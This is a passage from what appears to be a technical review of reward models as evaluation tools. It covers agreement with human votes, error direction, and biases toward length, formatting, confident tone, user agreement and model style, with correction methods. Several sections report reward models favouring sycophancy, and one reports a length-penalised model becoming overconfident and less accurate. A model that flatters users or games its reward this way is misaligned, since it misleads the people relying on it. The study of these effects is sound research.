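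Meta's Llama 2 team compared its reward scores with human ratings on a 7-point scale, which provides some of the most direct evidence in favour of scoring answers one at a time. Higher ratings went with higher scores for both helpfulness and safety. The team concluded that it could use the reward as a point-wise metric, which scores a single answer on its own, even though it had trained the reward model only on pairs.

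This supports using the score to tell poor answers from good ones. It is weaker support for comparing two versions of a model whose answers are nearly all good, because scores can follow a clear trend over the whole range from 1 to 7 and still contain many errors between neighbouring ratings. Meta also trained the reward model on comparisons it had collected itself, so a researcher who applies a borrowed reward model to new prompts cannot assume the same level of agreement.

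In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked two reward models against human votes on prompts from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. One was a proprietary model that LMArena trained on more than five million human preferences, and the other was the publicly available Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Both scored the same response pairs, and the researchers excluded ties.

| Kind of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
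|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

The proprietary model was more accurate than the public model on every kind of prompt. Its accuracy on everyday requests, coding and expert knowledge was close to the rate at which InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another. Its accuracy on mathematics was well above that rate, perhaps because people agree more when an answer is plainly right or wrong. The public model's accuracy on coding was barely distinguishable from guessing, given its margin of error of about 7 points.

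The proprietary model had an advantage, since the same organisation built it and runs the site that supplied the prompts and votes. But most researchers outside large companies can only use public reward models, so the right-hand column is more relevant to them. Of the four categories, everyday requests are the closest to the general prompts on which studies often report mean reward, and the public model was right on these about 60 per cent of the time.

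### Ranking answers and ranking models

All of these accuracies measure agreement on individual comparisons (segment-level agreement), but a study that compares mean rewards depends on whether reward models rank whole language models as people do (system-level agreement). Frick and colleagues measured both. For system-level agreement, they used each reward model's choices on the Chatbot Arena pairs to rank the 20 language models, then compared this ranking with the one from human votes. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

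| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation with human ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 0.65 |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of any reward model in the benchmark but the highest correlation with the human ranking of language models. This is possible because each language model appears in about 1,600 pairs. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to which model wrote the answer, they largely cancel out over that many comparisons. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favours longer answers, was more accurate, but its ranking matched the human ranking much less closely. Some language models write longer answers than others, so its errors repeatedly favoured the same models.

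System-level agreement, however, barely predicted the results of training. The copy of Llama trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 1173, no better than the original. Training relies on the reward model's choice between particular answers, where errors do not average out as they do in system-level scores. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a reward model that works well in training will work well for evaluation, or vice versa.

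A high correlation across 20 language models may also be easier to achieve than a correct comparison of two. The 20 models came from many developers and differed considerably in ability. Studies of fine-tuning often compare versions of a single model, and the versions' answers may differ less in quality than in length or tone.

Li and colleagues had 18 leading language models answer the same prompts, ranked the models by mean reward, and compared the rankings with LMArena's public leaderboards. With the proprietary reward model, the correlations were 0.85 for coding, 0.86 for mathematics and 0.87 for other expert knowledge. With the public reward model, they were 0.43, 0.50 and 0.22. The public model's correlation was lowest in expert knowledge, although its pairwise accuracy was higher there than in coding.

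Mean reward can therefore reproduce a human ranking quite well, at least when the reward model was trained on a very large number of similar votes. The public reward model, applied to the same answers in the same way, gave a ranking only loosely related to the human one. Each language model gave one answer per prompt, so chance variation between answers may explain some of the mismatch, but this affected both reward models equally.

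### Why the direction of errors matters

A short calculation shows how a less accurate reward model can give the better ranking. Suppose that people prefer model B's answer to model A's on a share *w* of prompts. Let $s_B$ be the reward model's accuracy on the prompts where B's answer is better, and $s_A$ its accuracy where A's is better. B wins a comparison when the reward model is right about a better answer from B or wrong about a better answer from A, so its measured win rate is

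$$\hat w = w\,s_B+(1-w)(1-s_A).$$

If the errors are symmetric, both accuracies equal some value *s*, and the formula becomes $\hat w-\tfrac12=(2s-1)(w-\tfrac12)$. B's lead over 50 per cent is multiplied by $2s-1$, so it shrinks but keeps its sign as long as the reward model does better than guessing. If B truly wins 60 per cent of comparisons and the reward model is right 70 per cent of the time, B's measured win rate is $0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3=0.54$.

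Now suppose the reward model is right 90 per cent of the time when A's answer is better and 50 per cent of the time when B's is. Its overall accuracy is $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.5=0.66$, only slightly lower than before. But B's measured win rate is $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.1=0.34$, so A, the worse model, appears to win by a wide margin. With these accuracies, B could never come out ahead, because its measured win rate would be only 50 per cent even if people preferred its answer on every prompt.

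| Accuracy when A is better | Accuracy when B is better | Overall accuracy | B's measured win rate (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 55% | 55% | 51% |
| 75% | 67% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 66% | 34% |

In the third row, where overall accuracy is 70 per cent, a difference of about eight points between the two accuracies is enough to erase a 60–40 lead. A reward model with symmetric errors would be better for this comparison even if its accuracy were only 55 per cent.

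Using more prompts can compensate for symmetric errors, but when the errors favour A, it only makes the wrong result look more certain. With *n* prompts, the margin of error on a win rate near 50 per cent is about $0.98/\sqrt n$ at the 95 per cent level. A study therefore needs about 100 prompts for a true win rate of 60 per cent to exceed 50 per cent by more than this margin. If the reward model has symmetric errors and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the study needs about 600 prompts. At 57.3 per cent, the public reward model's accuracy on coding in *DualEval*, it needs about 4,500. With symmetric errors at either accuracy, a study with 200 held-out prompts would usually fail to detect the difference, but a large enough study would detect it.

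The direction of the errors therefore matters more than the overall accuracy. Published benchmarks rarely help to establish that direction, because it depends on the two models in the study and benchmarks report accuracy over answers from many language models. For example, if B has learned a plainer style than A, a reward model that favours elaborate formatting will make more of its errors against B. The calculation is for win rates. For a mean reward, the size of each error also matters, so a few large errors in A's favour could have the same effect.

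### Agreement within a prompt

Researchers also report the correlation between scores and human ratings over a whole set of answers. This correlation combines two abilities: recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, and recognising the better answer to a given prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, separated them using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. Landesberg prompted GPT-5 to rate each answer from 0 to 100, instead of using a reward model trained on comparisons, and compared the ratings with a quality score already stored with each answer. The stored scores may contain errors.

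The correlation over all the answers was 0.47. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, which left only the differences between answers to the same prompt, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores. From these figures, the contribution of within-prompt agreement to the overall correlation is

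$$0.27\times\sqrt{0.26\times0.19}\approx0.06.$$

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had better answers on average.

The difference matters most when the scorer has to choose an answer. Picking whichever of the four answers GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21 per cent of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved. It found the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and answers to the same prompt often tied. Ordinary reward models output numbers with many decimal places and rarely produce ties, so the 21 per cent figure does not directly apply to them. Landesberg found a gap between the two correlations in all five of the language models tested on a smaller sample, including the best of them, GPT-5.2, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.70.

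The choice of answers can also inflate agreement. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the original answers apart. A benchmark with many obviously bad answers can therefore make a scorer look much better than it would be at comparing two competent models.

Landesberg considers overall correlations acceptable for ranking whole models, and reserves the within-prompt test for choosing between answers. That seems too lenient for studies in which both models answer the same prompts. The overall level of the scores on each prompt then cancels out, so the comparison depends on agreement within prompts, not on agreement about which prompts get better answers. Weak within-prompt agreement can still rank the models correctly if the errors favour neither model, because such errors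 average out over many prompts. But a high overall correlation is not evidence that the errors favour neither model. The same caution applies to the Llama 2 check, since some of the rise in scores with ratings could reflect easier prompts rather than better answers to the same prompt.

### Lessons from evaluation metrics

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation tested automatic scores against human judgement for years before reward models became common. Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, based partly on how little researchers in the two fields read each other's work. Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and found that citations between the fields made up less than 10 per cent of the total. Almost 40 per cent of the citations in reward-model papers were to other papers on reward models and reinforcement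 learning. Gehrmann classified the papers by keywords in their titles and abstracts, which probably missed some connections, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

Two small experiments test whether this separation does any harm. The first used a multilingual reward-model benchmark in which the task is to pick the better of two translations. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on the difficult pairs and compared it with the two best models already tested, GPT-4o and Aya Expanse 32B.

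| Translation | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| English to German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| Chinese to English | 59% | 77% | 76% |
| English to Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |

CometKiwi was clearly ahead only on translations into Chinese. It nearly matched the best result on translations into German and was well behind on translations into English. Gehrmann's claim that the small metric outperforms much larger models on non-English text is therefore slightly overstated, since Aya scored one point higher in German. Still, the three-year-old specialist metric was competitive on half of the test. The test's creators had concluded that hard translations required more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a specialist metric.

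The second experiment tested language models on SEAHORSE, a benchmark built for metrics. Gehrmann gave several language models the human annotators' instructions and had them decide whether the source article supported each of 7,793 summaries. Their decisions correlated with the human labels at between 0.42 and 0.50, compared with 0.59 for an older model trained on SEAHORSE. Gehrmann acknowledges that the older model may have benefited from learning these particular annotators' habits. The language models' accuracy was 70 to 74 per cent, about the same as the rate at which two annotators agreed.

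Both experiments used prompted language models, so they provide little direct evidence about reward models that output a score. They do show that a specialist scorer can beat a general one on its own task, so one is worth considering when a study covers a single kind of writing. In the SEAHORSE experiment, the two models with the longest reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed on 89 per cent of the summaries, much more often than people agreed with each other, but neither was especially close to the human labels. Gehrmann suggests that the two models rely on similar features of the text. Two automatic scorers can therefore make the same mistakes, and a result that holds under both may still be wrong.

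### Long texts and contested pairs

Most of these benchmarks use answers of a few hundred words at most. Huang and colleagues built one from longer texts in five categories: question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. In the writing category, which includes articles, stories and reports, the better answers average 2,779 tokens, roughly 2,000 words. In every category except reasoning, the reward model must pick the best of four answers.

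Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B had the highest overall score, 74.9, but a single reward model's scores varied widely between tasks. Skywork's model scored 87.5 on question answering and 57.3 on answers based on retrieved documents. A different reward model had the best score in writing, 83.1. Huang and colleagues also planted errors at different points in long answers and found that an error's position affected whether the scorers detected it.

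The writing result is weak evidence about literary quality, although it is above the 25 per cent that guessing would give. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored each answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the resulting choices, so no person chose the better texts. The better texts came mostly from large commercial models and the worse ones mostly from smaller models, so a reward model could do well by recognising a stronger model's work. The labels also depend on the procedure, since GPT-4o chose the labelled text only 56.9 per cent of the time when it had to pick the best of the four directly. A good score in this category shows that a reward model agrees with these two language models about long texts, but not whether readers would agree with either.

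Another way to look for weaknesses is to test reward models where they disagree. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* describes a contest between ten reward models on answers to 1,000 prompts. After rescaling the scores, the researchers calculated for every two reward models, R and S, and every pair of answers $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$D=\big|\,[r(a_1)-r(a_2)]-[s(a_1)-s(a_2)]\,\big|,$$

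where *r* and *s* are the two models' rescaled scores. *D* is largest when each reward model strongly favours a different answer. They kept the ten pairs of answers with the largest *D* for each of the 45 pairings of reward models, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer was better in each of the 450 cases. On a sample of 200 cases, its decisions matched the majority view of three human researchers 94.5 per cent of the time.

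The reward models' agreement with Claude ranged from 24.9 to 91.6 per cent. These figures are not ordinary accuracies, because they cover only cases where two reward models favoured different answers. One of the two must be right and the other wrong, so the average over all ten models has to be close to 50 per cent, and it is 49.9. A reward model with 24.9 per cent usually lost its disagreements with the others, but it may still be right about most ordinary pairs. Claude and the human majority agreed surprisingly closely. The cases that divided the reward models most sharply were evidently not hard for people to judge, so in many of them one reward model had clearly preferred the wrong answer by a large score margin. Such errors can change a mean reward considerably.

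The contest also produced a very different ranking from RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than its benchmark score would suggest and came last. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, which has the highest score on Huang and colleagues' long texts, came second to last, with 26 per cent. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B won. It had the lowest pairwise accuracy on Frick and colleagues' human votes but produced the best ranking of the 20 language models. Its position varies so much between tests that a single benchmark score is a poor guide to how well it would measure quality in a new study.

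## Features that raise the score without raising quality

When a reward model gives higher scores for a feature that doesn't make answers better, it favours language models whose answers have more of that feature. Length is the best-known example. Formatting, confident wording, agreement with the user and resemblance to certain language models' prose can have the same effect.

### How a feature enters the score

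A feature sometimes raises the score because the people or language models that label the training pairs favour it. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared the preferred and rejected answers in several preference datasets. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 acts as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, but the human voters did not. A reward model trained on these labels will reproduce the labellers' preferences, and more labels from the same source will not remove them.

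Telling the labeller not to favour a feature does not reliably stop the reward model from rewarding it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma labelled pairs of responses under the guidance of the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The reward model fitted to Gemma's labels was a weighted sum of written criteria, which made its preferences easy to inspect, and it gave sycophancy a positive weight.

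A feature can also enter the score because it accompanies better answers in the training pairs. Suppose a reward model computes $r=aq+b\ell$, where *q* is quality and ℓ is length, and that in every training pair the better answer is longer in proportion to its advantage, so that $\Delta\ell=k\,\Delta q$. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is

$$a\,\Delta q+b\,\Delta\ell=(a+bk)\,\Delta q.$$

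Suppose a reward model gives quality a weight of *a* and length a weight of *b*, and each unit of quality in the training data comes with *k* units of length. All values of *a* and *b* with the same $a+bk$ then fit the data equally well, including $a=0$, which makes the reward model a word counter. The mistake appears only on new answers, where length can change without quality. In real data, length tracks quality less closely, so a word counter ranks some pairs wrongly, but a network can detect length much more easily than correctness.

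Very few training pairs can bias a reward model. Zhang and colleagues removed every training pair that contained bold text or lists, then added back a small number in which the preferred answer had the feature and the rejected one did not. The reward model trained on the cleaned data chose the bold version of an answer over an otherwise identical plain one 57.5 per cent of the time. When pairs favouring bold made up 0.7 per cent of the data, the figure rose to 88 per cent. The same share of pairs favouring lists raised the preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 per cent. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a similar experiment with sycophantic phrases planted in a preference dataset. Of the reward models compared, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model was generally the least accurate on natural examples, particularly when much of the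 training data contained the phrases.

### Length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for several biases. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and were trained with the same procedure, but on top of different language models (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B). The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older model from OpenAssistant, built on the small network DeBERTa.

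For the length test, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect answer (184 words) to each of a set of school mathematics problems. It then rewrote the correct answers to average 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was the short or the long version. The first two columns of figures show the results, and the other two show results from tests of confidence and agreement.

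| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Favours a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
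| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but was right 84 per cent of the time when the correct answer was much longer. The four newer models favoured shorter answers, and the Allen Institute's model lost 25 points of accuracy on verbose answers. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. A reader might also dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem, but probably wouldn't choose a wrong answer over it.

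However, the newer models do not always give longer answers lower scores. On RewardBench 2, their scores correlate positively with length, between 0.27 and 0.47. Those figures pool answers to different prompts, but the sign also varies among answers to the same prompt. With 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, the average correlation between score and length was 0.13 for Skywork's Llama-based model and −0.06 for the Allen Institute's. Researchers therefore need to measure the effect of length with their own prompts and reward model, because a published figure may have the wrong sign.

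### Formatting, exclamation marks and emoji

To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues took answers that contained a feature and removed only that feature, which gave 200 matched pairs for each feature. The table shows how often three scorers from 2024 preferred the version with the feature, with ties counted as half. A result close to 50 per cent indicates little or no bias, and chance alone can account for a difference of about 7 points.

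| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | FsfairX | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 68.5% | 84.0% |
| Links | 87.3% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 59.5% | 30.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 28.5% | 38.0% |
| Emoji | 86.8% | 15.0% | 28.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every feature, but FsfairX usually scored answers lower for having emoji or exclamation marks. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to remove several biases, favoured bold text less than FsfairX did but favoured lists more.

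Shinoda and colleagues also split the original RewardBench by whether the better answer had more or fewer paragraph breaks, and did the same for exclamation marks. FsfairX was right on 93 per cent of pairs when the better answer had more paragraph breaks and 76 per cent when it had fewer. For exclamation marks, the figures were 91 and 71 per cent. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a much larger reward model, had smaller gaps, at 98 and 94 per cent for paragraph breaks and 98 and 91 per cent for exclamation marks. The two groups in each split contain different pairs, so some of each gap may arise because one group is harder.

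A win rate of 95.5 per cent for bold text shows how often the bold version scores higher but not by how much. Regression gives an answer in points. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in a public Anthropic preference dataset for 19 features, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted

$$r_{ij}=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t_{ij}(\tau)+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

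where $r_{ij}$ is the score of answer *j* to prompt *i*, $t_{ij}(\tau)$ is 1 if the answer has feature τ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever is particular to the prompt, including its undetermined constant. Each $\beta_\tau$ estimates how many points the feature adds.

In a regression on the scores of an OpenAssistant reward model, which ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, harmlessness added 2.09 points and eloquence 0.81. In an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on the dataset studied, eloquence added 1.40 points and harmlessness subtracted 0.85, so the training moved the score towards its intended target without removing the effect of style. The regression cannot prove that eloquence itself caused the 0.81-point increase, because eloquent answers may be better in ways that the other 18 labels miss. Revel and colleagues therefore also rewrote answers in a more positive tone,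 and found that the reward model then disagreed with the human choices more often.

### Confident tone and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues tested how expressed confidence affects scores by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers. A wrong answer is better with this hedge because it warns the reader, but the reward models nearly always gave the confident version a higher score. On mathematics questions, Skywork's Llama-based model scored the hedged wrong answer higher only 0.7 per cent of the time. Only one of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set showed a preference for hedging. Hedging also reduced the chance that a correct answer would outscore an incorrect one, by 23 percentage points on average.

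To test for agreement with the user, they added a user's suggested answer to the question. They kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion, so that ignorance could not explain any deference to the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Reward models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks differed greatly on this test, as the table shows for Skywork's Qwen 8B model and the Allen Institute's model. Both tests used single-sentence answers to questions with a known answer, so the effects could be larger or smaller in essays or advice.

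*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses fuller responses to test whether reward models favor agreement with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt containing such a belief, the researchers sampled 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. They compared the average scores of the two groups so that the wording of any one answer would not decide the result. The agreeing answers had the higher average on a substantial share of prompts, and slightly more often when the user pressed the point with a question such as "Are you sure?".

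### Resemblance to particular language models

Reward models may also favour text that resembles a particular language model's output. To measure this, Fein and colleagues calculated how predictable each completion was to ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For language model *m*, the predictability of completion *y* to prompt *x* is

$$s_m(x,y)=\frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{number of bytes in }y}.$$

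They divided by bytes because language models split text into tokens differently. This figure alone would mostly reflect how ordinary the text is, which may affect the score in its own right. They therefore subtracted the median for the other nine language models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(x,y)-\operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\,s_p(x,y).$$

If a completion has a value of −0.50 for Qwen2.5 7B and a median of −0.60 for the others, its Δs is 0.10, meaning it is unusually predictable to Qwen2.5 7B. Fein and colleagues correlated Δs with reward score over 4,800 completions that 24 language models wrote in reply to real users' prompts. The table shows the correlations for six of the ten styles.

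| Style | Skywork, Llama 8B | Allen Institute, Llama 8B | Skywork, Qwen 8B | Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.21 | 0.01 | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

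All five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5 7B, and four also gave higher scores to the style of Llama 3.1 8B. Only Skywork's Llama-based model clearly gave higher scores to either Gemma style in the table, and its correlation with Gemma 2 9B was very small, at 0.05. Over all ten styles, the average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, which corresponds to about 1 per cent of the variation in the ranking of scores. For the Qwen2.5 7B style and Skywork's smallest model, the figure was about 14 per cent of the variation.

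These correlations do not prove that the reward models overvalue a style. Qwen2.5 7B is a more capable writer than Llama 2 7B, so text that resembles its output may be better. The calculation also pools prompts, so differences between prompts may explain part of each correlation.

A reward model's preference for a style matters most when the reward model and the tested model come from the same family, such as a Llama-based reward model scoring a fine-tuned Llama. Any preference for the family's usual phrasing would then raise the tested model's scores. In a comparison of two fine-tuned versions of Llama, it would favour the one that had changed less from the original. Fein and colleagues report that Malik and colleagues, using a different method, found that reward models rank completions from their own lineage slightly higher on average.

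The correlations in the table follow model family less closely. Both Llama-based reward models favoured Qwen2.5 7B over Llama 3.1 8B, and Skywork's Qwen 8B model favoured Llama 3.1 8B over the model it was built from. The two 8B Skywork models have similar preferences for most styles despite starting from different families, which suggests that their shared preference data matters more than the starting model. Replacing a Llama-based reward model with a Qwen-based one is therefore a weak check if both were trained on the same preference pairs.

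### How a bias becomes a false difference

Suppose that every 100 extra tokens add 0.3 to the score, whatever they contain, and that fine-tuning lengthens answers by 150 tokens on average. Mean reward rises by $0.3\times1.5=0.45$ with no gain in quality. If the score difference on every prompt were 0.45, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that people prefer the new answers 61 per cent of the time. With several features, the measured difference between two models is approximately

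$$\Delta\bar r=\Delta\bar q+\sum_k \beta_k\,\Delta\bar f_k,$$

where $\Delta\bar q$ is the real difference in quality on the score's scale, $\Delta\bar f_k$ is the difference in the average amount of feature *k*, and $\beta_k$ is what the reward model wrongly pays for each unit of it. A real decline can disappear in the sum. If quality falls by 0.2 while the extra length adds 0.45, mean reward still rises by 0.25.

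Even a weak correlation between length and score can raise the mean score substantially. Scores from Skywork's Llama-based model had a correlation of 0.13 with length within AlpacaEval prompts, so length accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in score. If fine-tuning lengthens answers by 1.5 standard deviations and the relationship is linear, the mean score rises by 0.2 standard deviations. In a study with 500 prompts and one answer per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06 standard deviations. If the correlation reflected only bias, length alone would therefore produce a highly statistically significant difference.

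Reward-model scores can also hide an improvement. Suppose that a hedge lowers an answer's score by one point, and that fine-tuning a model to express uncertainty raises its share of hedged answers from 5 to 25 per cent. The model's mean reward falls by 0.2, even if every hedge is justified. Training a policy against the reward model tends to enlarge such differences, but any fine-tuning that changes how a model writes can produce them.

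### Adjusting for length

The simplest correction for a comparison of two models is a regression on the differences between their answers. For each prompt, let $d_i$ be model B's score minus model A's, and $\Delta L_i$ the difference in length. The researcher fits

$$d_i=\alpha+\beta\,\Delta L_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

and reports α, the estimated lead of B when the two answers are equally long. In the example above, β would be 0.003 per token and α would be zero. The estimate is reliable only if B's answers are sometimes shorter than A's or about the same length. If B's answers are always at least 100 tokens longer, α depends on an extrapolation to a case that never occurs in the data.

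Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses a related method to estimate what a model's win rate would be at equal length. Fein and colleagues point out that it learns one adjustment for all prompts, although the effect of length can vary between them. They found a clear example of this problem in local regression, which estimates the usual score at each length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval prompts, local regression reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and the four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers. A correction can therefore remove most of the pooled correlation without reducing the correlation within prompts.

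The RM-Bench benchmark can reveal overcorrection. The better answer has the more elaborate style in its Easy pairs and the plainer style in its Hard pairs, so a reward model unaffected by style would do about equally well on both. Shinoda and colleagues tested the original FsfairX, a version with a penalty of 0.001 points per character, and a version with local regression. The last two columns show the measured win rates that the earlier formula gives for these accuracies, assuming the accuracies carry over to two new models, one with a plainer style than the other.

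| Version of FsfairX | Accuracy, Easy | Accuracy, Hard | Plainer model's measured win rate (true rate 60%) | More elaborate model's measured win rate (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 49.8% | 35% | 73% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 43% | 66% |
| Local regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 64% | 44% |

The original reward model would score the plainer model lower even when people preferred it. Local regression would reverse the error and score the more elaborate model lower even when people preferred that one. The length penalty narrows the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from about 39 points to 23 without reversing it, but it still scores the plainer model lower when that model is better. Overall accuracy on RM-Bench barely reflects these changes, since it is 71.3 per cent for both the original and local regression and 73.0 per cent for the length penalty. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B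 scores high on the original RewardBench but reaches only 52.4 per cent accuracy on the Hard pairs.

### Editing the reward model

Other corrections change the reward model's internal calculations. Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, targets length, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the words of the prompt. It uses 500 examples from RewardBench to find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature. When scoring a new answer, it fixes those neurons at their median activity, so that they no longer vary with the answer. The edited neurons make up less than 2 per cent of the network.

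CIRM avoids the sharp trade-offs of local regression largely because it changes so little. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, it raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter reward model from 45.7 to 47.6 per cent and lowered FsfairX's from 49.8 to 49.0. It had somewhat more effect when the researchers used the edited reward models to choose training pairs. In most cases, the resulting language models had higher win rates on AlpacaEval, with and without length control, than those trained with the unedited versions. This supports using CIRM for training, but its effect on RM-Bench is too small for it to correct a comparison of mean rewards.

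Fein and colleagues remove a direction instead of a set of neurons. Their direction for length is the difference between the network's average final internal representation of verbose answers and that of concise ones. They then subtract the part along this direction from each new answer's representation. This correction raised the Allen Institute's model's accuracy on verbose answers from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent and hardly changed its accuracy on concise ones. A similar correction for hedging reduced the average loss of accuracy from 23 points to almost nothing. Each correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by less than a point.

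The method failed to correct for agreement with the user. Removing that direction often reduced agreement with correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones, apparently because the reward models represent both in much the same way. Fein and colleagues also found no single direction that captured the preference for a language model's style. Where the method does work, it can change the scale of the scores. In one Skywork model, the correction for hedging cut the average gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 points to 5.2. Mean rewards from before and after a correction are therefore not comparable, so a study comparing two models needs to score both with the same corrected reward model.

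These methods require the researcher to name the bias in advance. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) partly automates this choice. It uses preference pairs and rewritten answers to learn which internal patterns correspond to a list of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute, it then prepares an edit that changes only the reward model's last step, the weighted sum that produces the score. Given a new set of answers, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and applies the most relevant edits, without needing to know which answers people prefer.

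The version that combines several edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent across five reward models. On a set of Chatbot Arena pairs in which style conflicts with the human vote, the average rose from 33 to 51 per cent, a large gain that still leaves the reward models at about chance. The main comparison also relies on tests in which superficial features mislead. An overcorrected reward model would do well on such tests too, as local regression did on the Hard pairs. Accuracy on the Easy pairs would show whether the edits go too far.

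Correcting for one feature can also shift the problem to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with and without a length penalty on the reward. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy differed from the starting model's. A plausible reason is that dropping hedges shortens an answer without lowering its reward, since reward models already score hedged answers lower. A study that adjusts only for length could likewise leave differences in confidence uncorrected.

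### When length or structure is part of quality

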